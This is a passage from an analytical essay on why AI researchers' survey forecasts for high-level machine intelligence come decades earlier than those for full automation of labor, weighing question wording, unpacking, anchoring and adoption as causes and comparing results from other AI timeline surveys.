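The same researchers don't seem to be that pessimistic. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, on average, they gave a 14.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe within 100 years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a lesser disaster could also halt research, but a two-in-three chance within ten years is far higher. The missing line may explain some of the gap, but it can't plausibly explain most of it.

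### Whether FAOL could come first

Some tasks, such as solving a crossword or finding the way around a childhood home in the dark, belong to no occupation. If "every task" includes these, machines might be able to do every job while still failing at some task, in which case FAOL would come before HLMI.

It is unclear whether the definition of HLMI includes tasks that nobody is paid to do. It compares machines with "human workers", which suggests paid work. *Forecasting AI Progress* has a broader definition, which covers "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently" and doesn't mention workers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) counts only tasks that people are currently paid to do. If only paid tasks count, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, but if unpaid tasks count too, FAOL should arrive first.

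Some readers also argue that HLMI suggests one general system that can learn any task, while FAOL requires only that someone could build a suitable machine for each job. The FAOL definition does say that machines "could be built", whereas the HLMI question asks about HLMI "existing". Building a separate machine for each job should be easier than building one machine that can do everything, and a machine may be feasible years before it exists. Both differences should make FAOL earlier than HLMI, so it is even harder to explain why respondents forecast FAOL to come later.

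### How large a gap the wording allows

Read literally, the two definitions leave almost no room for full automation of labor (FAOL) to arrive later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is the order the surveys find. The cost of combining automated tasks into whole occupations could delay FAOL by a few years, or perhaps by a decade if that cost is high and falls slowly. A much longer delay is possible only if "task" or "every" is not taken literally.

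Machines could be able to do nearly every task at a time when almost no job was fully automatable, even though the share of tasks they can do and the share of jobs they can fully automate must reach 100% together. Suppose each job consists of 50 tasks, and the tasks that machines can't do are scattered among jobs at random. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, the chance that they can do every part of a given job is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they can do 99% of tasks, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

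Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how long those last tasks might take. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and the median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. If HLMI meant 90% of tasks and FAOL meant 99%, these forecasts would put the two milestones 25 years apart, less than half the smallest gap in the four surveys. The last 1% of tasks could take much longer, but the HLMI definition includes those tasks too.

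ESPAI also asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely it is that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" soon afterwards. In 2023 the median answers from 282 people were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, according to AI Impacts. thezvi objects that a machine able to do everything better than people would be vastly better from the start. The definition of HLMI doesn't guarantee this, since a machine that was 1% better and 1% cheaper at every task would satisfy it.

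Machines that were vastly better at all professions would satisfy the definition of FAOL, so these answers imply at least a 60% chance of FAOL within thirty years of HLMI. Combined with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, they imply at least a 30% chance of FAOL by 2077. This calculation is crude because it mixes medians and averages from different people. Linear interpolation between the FAOL forecasts for 2051 and 2110 gives about 33% for 2077, just above the minimum derived from a much harder milestone.

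Grace and colleagues write that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, but that participants may think of the two as less closely connected. According to Portfolio, the team also says that the reason for the gap in the 2024 results is unclear and that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute to it. But the definitions alone can justify a delay of perhaps ten years at most, and the 2024 gap is more than five times as long.

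## Possible causes of the gap

Since the definitions justify a delay of about a decade at most, most of the gap must come from how researchers read the two questions or how they arrive at their answers. The 2023 forecasts imply that the cause affects at least 30% of researchers, so a misreading by one respondent in ten can't produce the gap by itself.

### Looking for the hardest job

Someone who reads "all occupations" can think of particular jobs, such as judge, nurse or plumber, and focus on whichever seems hardest for a machine. Tasks are much harder to list, so the HLMI group may consider "every task" as a whole and answer from a general sense of how fast AI is improving.

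The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain why this could matter in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and a description that lists the possibilities brings more evidence to mind than one that sums them up. They call listing the possibilities "unpacking". Each description has some amount of support, s, and the judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

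P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking B raises s(B) and so lowers the probability of A, although B still describes the same event.

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had various causes. They gave "unnatural causes" 32% on average, but their estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

A researcher estimating the chance that machines can do all occupations by 2043 may unpack the alternative, that at least one occupation is left, by thinking of surgeons, then judges, then AI researchers. This makes full automation look less likely. The HLMI group could similarly unpack the possibility that at least one task is left, but may never do so.

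The 2023 averages for 20 years ahead correspond to odds of about 0.53 for HLMI (34.7%) and 0.14 for FAOL (12.3%). To explain this gap, unpacking would have to multiply the support for "something is left" by about 3.8 (3.5 using the 10-year averages). In the experiment on causes of death, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.4, if the 53% is treated as the probability of the unpacked description. Explaining the survey gap would take a larger effect, but there are also far more occupations to think of than there were causes of death on the students' list.

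The same factor of 3.8 fits the rest of the 2023 curves well. Dividing the odds by 3.8 turns 79% into 50%, and in Adamczewski's rerun the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, the same year the FAOL curve reaches 50%. Dividing by 3.8 also turns 30% into about 10%, and the HLMI curve reaches 30% around 2036, a year before the FAOL curve reaches 10%. This is only weak evidence for support theory, because anything that lowered the odds by a similar factor at every date would fit equally well. It also counts against any cause that would delay the FAOL curve by the same number of years at every probability.

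Research on conjunctions suggests that the HLMI date may also be too early. A conjunction is an event that happens only if several other things all happen, and people tend to overestimate its probability. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although the chance of winning it was only about 48% (0.9⁷). They seem to have started from 90% and not adjusted down far enough.

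HLMI requires machines to be capable of every task, and FAOL requires the same for every job, so a single missing task or job is enough to delay them. The survey results suggest that researchers allow for this with jobs but not with tasks. In 2023, the HLMI date was later than the dates for all 39 narrow tasks except the unsolved mathematics problem, so researchers predicted no extra time between the hardest task on the list and every task. In 2016, the date for all occupations was 85 years later than the date for surgeons. The comparison is loose, because the team chose the tasks and jobs for other reasons, and a list of 39 tasks may include some of the hardest.

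Unpacking doesn't explain the whole gap. In 2023 respondents gave a later date for surgeons alone than for HLMI, even though a question about surgeons doesn't prompt them to think about other occupations. They might unpack the surgeon's working day instead, but then the effect would come from thinking about a concrete job, not from the word "all".

A survey could test whether unpacking causes the gap by having a random half of the HLMI group first name a task that they expect machines to master among the last, as only the FAOL group does now. If unpacking is the cause, that half's HLMI dates should be decades later than the other half's.

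### Answers given just before

Researchers in the FAOL group enter fifteen numbers before they forecast FAOL, and the last three are for a job they expect to be among the last automated.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

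Unlike the wheel, the anchor in the survey logically limits the answer. FAOL can't come before the last occupation is automatable, so a researcher who has just written 80 years for the last job can't consistently write 40 for FAOL. The order of the questions might therefore make the FAOL answer both later and more carefully considered. If so, the HLMI answers, which researchers give without this preparation, would be less reliable.

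Earlier questions can also change what people think about, even when they don't supply a number. Survey researchers call this a context effect. In *Priming and Communication* (1988), Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers correlated at −0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. Similarly, after thinking about surgeons and shop assistants, researchers may forecast FAOL by thinking about particular workplaces, while the HLMI group may think about AI's recent progress.

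Context can strongly affect forecasts about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers may be less susceptible to these effects because of their expertise and quantitative training.

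Some of ESPAI's other results suggest that experts' answers are often stable when the wording changes. In 2023, half of the respondents who rated how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias, and it made no difference to the answers. Three differently worded questions about human extinction also gave fairly similar results, with medians of 5% or 10%. None of these questions asked for a date, though, and dates leave much more room for answers to vary.

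The dates for most of the four occupations moved later and then earlier along with the FAOL date. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a change in who responded, because the same people answer both sets of questions and a group with more sceptics would give later dates for both. Of the 18 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 also had later dates in the newer surveys, although no one forecasts them as part of the FAOL block. Concrete milestones in general seem to have moved later, with or without an anchor.

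It is also unclear whether the first twelve numbers respondents give make their FAOL forecast earlier or later. These include forecasts for truck drivers and retail salespeople, whose early dates might make the FAOL forecast earlier. The question order can't explain why respondents in 2023 gave a later date for surgeons than for HLMI, since they forecast surgeons near the start, with only truck drivers above them in the grid.

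A survey could easily test anchoring and context effects together by moving the FAOL question to the top of its block for a random half of the group. If the earlier answers cause the gap, most of it should disappear for these respondents. To separate anchoring from context, another group could name the last job to be automated without giving any numbers for it.

### Adoption in place of feasibility

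Researchers may also answer the FAOL question by forecasting when people will stop working. They would then allow for licensing laws, unions, customers who want a human, and firms that are slow to replace their equipment, although the survey instructions exclude such factors. The wording may encourage this reading, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in society, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a kind of machine. Some may also give a later date because they find a world without work hard to imagine or unpleasant to predict.

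Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in their preprint on the 2023 survey, name this as a possible cause based on their experience testing questions. Grace describes these tests as having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think the questions mean and how they are working out their answers. The team suggests in the preprint that people might take FAOL to require adoption, or might count physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks. The passage doesn't include the number of test-respondents who did either, and the team left it out of their 2025 journal paper. They do mention interviews with AI researchers and students in the journal paper, but they used those to design new questions, and the HLMI and FAOL questions date from 2016.

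Some respondents misunderstood parts of the survey. In 2023, the team discarded 117 answers from 67 people who seem to have thought that their probabilities for three different years should add up to 100%. The team also suspected that people had misunderstood a question about what had driven AI progress, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

An adoption reading would also explain some of the most extreme forecasts. If respondents took FAOL to mean that machines had actually taken over every job, one permanently protected profession would prevent it. A researcher who expects some judges always to be human could sensibly write 0% for every year on the form, as at least 15% of the fixed-years group did for FAOL. But someone who thinks the technology is very far off would also write 0%.

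Most respondents seem not to have been thinking about law or custom, judging by the jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated. Computing and mathematics came first and the sciences second. No law requires a programmer or a chemist to be human, and few customers would care. If most respondents had been thinking about barriers to adoption, judges, priests and politicians should have been more prominent. Management and healthcare, which came lower in the top five, fit either reading. The date for AI researcher also suggests that adoption wasn't the main concern, because it is later than the date for HLMI even though AI companies have a strong incentive to use a machine that does this job better and more cheaply.

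The FAOL block also repeats the instruction about feasibility, so its respondents get more reminders than the HLMI group. Some respondents surely still miss it, but at least 30% of researchers would have to read the question as being about adoption for that misreading alone to explain the gap.

The survey could test whether adoption causes the gap by asking for two dates for each occupation, one for when someone could build the machine and one for when machines will do most of the work. Respondents could then account for law and custom in the second date. If adoption is the cause, the first date should be close to the HLMI date and the second should be decades later.

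### What researchers take "task" to mean

In machine learning, "task" usually means something with a data set and a score, such as labelling images or answering a fixed list of exam questions. Researchers used to this meaning might read "every task" as every problem of that kind. They would then forecast HLMI for the year when machines outperform people on every benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems), and leave out work that takes months and has no clear end point.

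AI Impacts itself uses the word in this sense later in the 2022 questionnaire, where it asks how close AI software is to human level "at the tasks studied in this area". The projection from those answers was close to the HLMI date in 2023, as one would expect if respondents had the same sort of task in mind for both, but the projection is too crude to show much.

Two of the 2023 milestones make a better comparison, because both concern AI research. One is a narrow task: given a one-sentence research question, a machine carries out a machine-learning study and writes a paper good enough for a leading conference. The other is the occupation of AI researcher. The 50% date for the paper is earlier than the one for HLMI, and the date for the occupation is later. Respondents therefore seem to think that much of their own job lies outside the self-contained study, perhaps in choosing the question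 or in dropping an unproductive project after a year.

The paper is an easier milestone in other ways too. A lab only has to be able to build the system within a year, the paper only has to be acceptable, and cost doesn't matter. Grace and colleagues caution that the questions about tasks, occupations and the two general milestones have different formats, which may affect the answers. Still, this comparison comes closer than any other in the survey to showing that researchers treat a job as more than its tasks.

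It also counts against the preprint's suggestion about physical work. If respondents included physical work only when asked about occupations, the jobs they expect to be automated after HLMI should be manual ones. But AI research involves little manual work, and neither construction nor repair was among the five job families that respondents most often named as the last to be automated.

A narrow reading of "task" can explain why respondents expect a single demanding job to be automated later than HLMI, but not why they expect all jobs to be automated so much later than a single one. In 2016, they expected surgeons' work to be automated before HLMI, so whatever separates surgeons from the last occupation must account for most of the gap in that round. That difference would be easier to explain if respondents were searching for exceptions when asked about all jobs.

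Adding a sentence to the HLMI definition, such as "Count doing a whole occupation for many years as a task," would test the narrow reading. If respondents currently leave such work out, the HLMI date should move towards the FAOL date. Another version could restrict the question to tasks that take a person less than a day. If that gave the same date as the present wording, it would suggest that respondents were already thinking of short tasks.

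### The last year on the form

The fixed-years form ends at 40 years for HLMI and at 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that this difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and that they kept it so the rounds would remain comparable.

Respondents may treat the years on a form as a hint about which dates are reasonable. Or they may fill the three boxes with rising probabilities, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, without paying much attention to the years. A respondent who did this would put 60% in the last box whether their group's form listed 40 years there or 50.

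Even then, the effect would be small. The last year is 25% further away for FAOL, so stretching the HLMI group's 34 years in this form by the same proportion would give about 42. Only half of the respondents get this form, so the combined forecast would probably shift by around four years.

The gap also appears in the answers for 10 and 20 years ahead and in the fixed-probabilities form, neither of which this mistake can affect. A survey could easily test whether the mistake contributes to the gap by asking a random part of the sample about the same three years for both milestones, though changing the last year may also change the fitted curve beyond that year.

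### Which causes fit a narrowing gap

The questions hardly changed between rounds, so almost the same words produced a gap of 104 years in 2022 and 56 in 2024.

A cause that delays FAOL by a fixed time doesn't explain why the gap shrank. If researchers added a century for law and custom in 2022, they should have added about a century in 2024 as well. Slow adoption could still explain the gap if researchers also came to expect faster adoption, which is plausible because ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. But no answer in the survey tests this additional assumption.

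A cause that multiplies the wait fits the results much better. In 2022 the wait for FAOL was about 3.7 times the wait for HLMI. If that ratio had stayed the same, the gap would have been 66 years in 2023, when the wait for HLMI was 24 years, and 49 years in 2024, when it was 18. The actual gaps were 69 and 56 years.

If unpacking lowers the odds by the same factor in each round, and the HLMI curve moves closer to the present without changing its general shape, both waits shrink in proportion. Anchoring on the occupations fits the fall between 2022 and 2023, when the occupations' dates also moved earlier. The narrow reading of "task" is compatible with a narrowing gap but doesn't predict one. The outcome depends on whether researchers became optimistic about long, open-ended work as quickly as they did about short tasks, and the slight rise in the ratio suggests they were slightly slower.

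None of these causes explains why the gap grew from 77 to 104 years between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved by only a year. Chance may explain much of the increase. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The FAOL date is unstable even in a large sample because it depends heavily on extrapolating the fitted curves. When Grace and colleagues divided the 2023 respondents by where they had published, the two groups' dates differed by about six years for FAOL and by three months for HLMI.

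### An experiment that would separate the causes

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that separates these causes. The 2024 round apparently didn't settle the question, since Portfolio reports that the team is still unsure why the gap exists. Adamczewski's pooled forecast can't show why the two groups' answers differ.

Both groups can write optional comments, and examining these first would take less work than running a new study. Readers who didn't know which question a comment belonged to could count how often people mention laws, physical work or a particular job. The journal paper's discussion of the gap doesn't use these comments.

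The experiment needs four randomly assigned groups. Two would forecast "every task" and two "all occupations". Within each pair, one group would first answer the existing questions about occupations, including the one about the last job, and the other would go straight to the forecast. All four would get the same sentence about science continuing and the same three years. Two groups would closely resemble the present HLMI and FAOL groups, and the other two would be new. The table shows the results to expect in the new groups if a single cause explained the whole gap.

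| Cause | "All occupations", with no job questions first | "Every task", after the job questions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the hardest job | Late | Later than now, if the jobs also bring hard tasks to mind |
| Answers given just before | Early, near the present HLMI date | Late, near the present FAOL date |
| Adoption in place of feasibility | Late | Early |
| Narrow reading of "task" | Late | Early, unless the jobs broaden the reading |

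Comparing the four groups would clearly show how much of the gap depends on the earlier questions. It would do less to separate the other three causes, since each would produce a late date for "all occupations" even if that question were asked alone. Separating them would require some of the wording changes described above, such as counting whole occupations as tasks or asking about adoption separately.

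The survey is large enough to split respondents into four groups. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, so each group would have about 620 people, three times as many as answered the FAOL question in 2022. Adding two or three more wordings would still leave more than 300 people in each group.

After the first forecast, every respondent would answer the other question and then see both answers side by side. Someone who answered 2045 for every task (HLMI) and 2110 for all occupations (FAOL) could change either date, or keep both and name a job that would remain in 2046 and the part of it that isn't a task. If most people moved FAOL earlier, that would suggest they had overlooked the connection between tasks and jobs. If they moved HLMI later, they had probably not thought hard enough about "every task" the first time. Those who kept both dates would have to explain what they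 meant, which no round of the survey has yet required.

Respondents who see that their two forecasts conflict may revise one just to look consistent. The comparison between the four groups should therefore use only the first forecast, which respondents would give before they knew a second question was coming.

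## What other surveys find under other definitions

As defined, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at most a few years apart. Other surveys have used milestones that really are easier or harder to reach. If researchers pay close attention to definitions, they should give earlier dates for the easier milestones.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace surveys of this kind back to 1972, when most participants in a London lecture series said that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists 19 surveys by 2022 and reports that most of the combined forecasts since 2016 fall between 2040 and 2070.

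Four of the older surveys have clear definitions that differ from ESPAI's. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed three new groups using Müller and Bostrom's definition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran their survey in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in 2019.

| Year | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
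|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2017 | 200 AI researchers | The same | 2061 |
| 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | The same | 2065 |
| 2017 | 548 readers of a news site | The same | 2039 |
| 2018 | 164 people at AI conferences | 50% of paid tasks, at least as well as a typical human | 2028 |
| 2018 | The same people | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
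| 2018 | The same people | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| 2019 | 289 machine-learning researchers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

### Most professions, as well as a typical human

Müller and Bostrom's milestone is easier to reach than HLMI because it covers most professions rather than every task, requires machines only to match a typical person, and sets no limit on their cost. Its median date was 2040, which is 21 years before the first ESPAI date for HLMI. An earlier date is what we would expect if respondents had weighed the definition.

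Walsh suspected that the choice of respondents mattered more. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like ability. People who work on AGI may be more inclined to expect it soon. The response rate was 64% among delegates to that conference, compared with 31% among everyone invited, and the delegates who replied tended to give earlier dates than the other groups.

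When Walsh put the same definition to authors from two general AI conferences, their median date was 2061. Readers of an article on The Conversation, a news site, gave 2039, so changing only the respondents moved the date by more than twenty years. ESPAI's respondents had also given 2061 for HLMI the year before. Researchers from general conferences therefore did not give an earlier date for the easier milestone.

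Walsh's survey also allows a loose comparison with FAOL, because it asked about professions. Before giving a date, his respondents marked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. ESPAI's FAOL groups consider five occupations before their forecast, and their combined dates have all been 2098 or later. Thinking about particular jobs evidently doesn't always make a forecast that late. Walsh's definition required only most professions, so respondents could ignore the hardest ones, which fits the suggestion that FAOL respondents try to think of the hardest job to automate. But Walsh's respondents also had to choose their dates from a short list that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", which may have kept their answers early.

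Their two sets of answers were at least consistent. People who marked fewer occupations as at risk typically gave later dates for HLMI.

The one survey that used a much harder milestone is of little help because it offered only four answers. In March 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when there would be an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh reports that 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

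### Shares of tasks, judged by the same people

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked each respondent about several milestones, so differences between samples can't affect the comparison. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked what share of paid tasks AI systems could do. The median forecasts for a 50% chance of automation were 10 years for half of these tasks, 25 years for 90% of them and 50 years for 99%. Researchers give much earlier dates for easier milestones when they see them one after another.

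However, the layout encouraged longer estimates for higher percentages. Successive pages asked about 50% to 99% of tasks, and someone who has just entered 25 years for 90% can't consistently enter fewer for 99%. The survey shows that researchers can take a definition into account when the questionnaire draws attention to it. Most other surveys show each person a single definition, with nothing to compare it to.

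Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave dates more than 5,000 years away, which the team counted as "never", for 99% of tasks, but only five did so for half of all tasks. Some who gave such dates used the comment box to say they meant the milestone would never happen or was impossible.

Asking about one system that could do everything, instead of a collection of specialised ones, made less difference. It added 7.5 years to the median date for 90% of tasks and did not change the median for 99%, although the fitted curves put the 99% milestones for the two versions six years apart. ESPAI's gap therefore probably doesn't depend much on whether respondents imagine one machine or many.

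Respondents to Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey expected machines to match a typical human at 99% of paid tasks by 2068. ESPAI's respondents, in both 2016 and 2022, expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by about 2060. Gruetzemacher's milestone is easier but got the later date, perhaps because the survey asked about rising percentages of tasks, which made people think about the tasks that would be left.

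### A looser definition and almost the same date

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively "perform almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant". The machines had to do each task better than the median human paid to do it in 2019. The tasks were those in O*NET, a database of what current occupations involve, and respondents were told to ignore any that law or culture reserves for humans. (The broader definition in the paper's abstract leaves out the restriction to paid work.)

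This milestone is clearly easier to reach than ESPAI's HLMI. Nearly a tenth of paid tasks can be left to humans, the machines have to beat only the median worker, and their cost doesn't matter. Yet its 50% date was 2060, two years later than the 2058 that Zhang's team found for HLMI when they reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with the same method.

Either most respondents paid little attention to the definition, or researchers had grown more pessimistic since 2016 and the easier definition happened to cancel this out. The team could check for a change of opinion because it had also sent ESPAI's original HLMI question again to all 352 people who answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts.

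Between 2016 and 2019, the combined 50% date of these 49 people moved from 2062 (46 years away) to 2076 (57 years away). With so few people, the change could easily be chance, and neither of the team's two tests on the combined curves found a significant difference. A further test on the individual answers gave a p-value of 0.03 for those who got the fixed-years form and 0.86 for those who got the fixed-probabilities form. If people had generally lost confidence in AI, the change should have appeared in both groups.

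The next ESPAI round, in 2022, is also evidence against a real change of opinion. A new sample answered the strict question and again gave 2060, so researchers would have had to become much more pessimistic by 2019 and then recover within three years. A simpler explanation is that most of Zhang's new respondents had a date in mind for human-level AI and gave it without thinking much about the remaining tenth of tasks.

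Some evidence from the same survey suggests that the definition did matter. In 2019, the returning respondents gave 2076 for the strict milestone, while the new ones gave 2060 for the loose one, 16 years earlier. But Zhang and colleagues didn't assign the definitions at random, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The returning respondents' dates were already four years later than those of the full 2016 sample. Fewer of them also had a first degree from Asia (14%, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply again), and people with such degrees tend to expect HLMI sooner.

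A comparison with the 2018 survey again suggests inattention. Gruetzemacher's milestone of 90% of paid tasks is almost the same as Zhang's, and both teams drew respondents from the 2018 ICML conference, but Gruetzemacher's date is 2043 and Zhang's is 2060. Zhang's team called its milestone "human-level machine intelligence", which may have brought to mind something more impressive than the definition described, while Gruetzemacher's team avoided such names and asked about percentages. Part of the difference probably comes from the samples, since more than a quarter of Gruetzemacher's respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, where people gave earlier dates.

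Each of Zhang's respondents also forecast dates for three narrower milestones, such as machines folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The team found no correlation between these dates and the same person's date for human-level machine intelligence. Three milestones are too few to measure anyone's outlook well, but some correlation should have appeared if respondents had estimated when machines would master most tasks by thinking about particular ones.

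For these narrow milestones, the 2019 survey used a harder definition than ESPAI. It asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", while ESPAI asks when a leading lab could do it. Here too, the harder definition did not lead to later dates, as it should have. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 got earlier dates in 2019 than in 2016, and the date for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034.

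If researchers overlook the difference between 90% of paid tasks and every task, a detail as small as the missing line about science is unlikely to explain much of ESPAI's gap. More noticeable features of the FAOL question, such as the grid of jobs or the phrase "all occupations", are more likely explanations.

### The effect of the answer form

Zhang and colleagues also compared the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, and found the same pattern as ESPAI. The paper says that fixed probabilities made the new respondents' timelines 57% shorter, but its regression gives a smaller effect. The regression predicts the logarithm of the wait, and the coefficient for fixed probabilities is −0.570. To turn this into a ratio of waits:

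e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

Respondents given fixed probabilities therefore estimated waits about 43% shorter. The standard error of 0.195 implies a 95% range of roughly 17% to 61% shorter. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, fixed probabilities halved the wait, which is within that range.

Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to add that none of the significant results would remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The ESPAI rounds make the framing result more credible than it would be alone. The same people who seem to have overlooked a substantial change in the definition were probably also influenced by whether they were asked for years or for percentages.

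### Forecasting AGI and forecasting agreement about it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. A separate group is made up of superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

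The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post describes a different milestone, in which a system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

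Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would reach that agreement if they did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 therefore isn't comparable with ESPAI's 50% dates, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall probability for 2050:

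0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

By 2065 the figure is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% around 2057, about 15 years after the latest ESPAI date for HLMI and four decades before the date for FAOL. The gap with HLMI is striking because the panel's milestone excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, although its requirement for a 90th-percentile professional makes it harder. Like FAOL, the panel's question mentions "every" occupation, but it lets a tenth of the tasks in each one remain.

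Some of the difference may come from asking about agreement. A panel might recognise AGI only years after it arrives, or declare it too soon. The probability that the panel agrees is:

P(agreement) = P(AGI) × P(agreement, if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(agreement, if no AGI)

Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will exist by 2100 could answer 80% without contradiction, if they think the panel has an 88% chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 10% chance of announcing it if it doesn't. Someone who is 80% sure and trusts the panel completely could give the same answer.

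An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute over this in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. Another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, had spotted the problem first.

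titotal shows how far the possible answers can differ for someone who really does believe that rapid progress is 23% likely. Suppose this person thinks that most panelists will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

The expected share of votes is yet another quantity. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 panelists choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and about 11 choose it otherwise. (titotal writes 13 at one point, but the results imply 11.) The average, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, is about 20 panelists, or 35%. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so this average is the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the more likely outcome, 11 panelists or about 20%.

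Few respondents are likely to have worked through this during a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. titotal therefore thinks nobody can be sure which question respondents were answering.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. Its report now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress best matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. It defended asking about the panel's future views, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but a vote would give it a result to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the question can get useful information even from a stubborn expert, who may be able to predict colleagues'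 views without agreeing with them. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings.

titotal agrees that scoreable questions are worth having, but recommends asking people directly for their own probability as well. This would separate someone who doubts AI progress from someone who doubts the panel.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032. Respondents could only choose the closest of the three scenarios, and Bouchard thinks such an ambitious starting point may have influenced their answers.

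The 2026 AGI question avoids part of the earlier problem by asking for the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes. But a heading in the institute's post says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast "that it will occur by ...", and again doesn't mention the panel.

In another survey about agreement, reported in Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45% of respondents thought a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved was likely, and 49% thought it unlikely.

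### Researchers who say AGI already exists

In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% said it could never be built.

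The first two answers total 46.6%, and the third brings the total to 66%, so the median respondent expected AGI in three to five years, if not sooner. Respondents chose a period and gave no probabilities, so this median is not quite the same as a 50% date in ESPAI.

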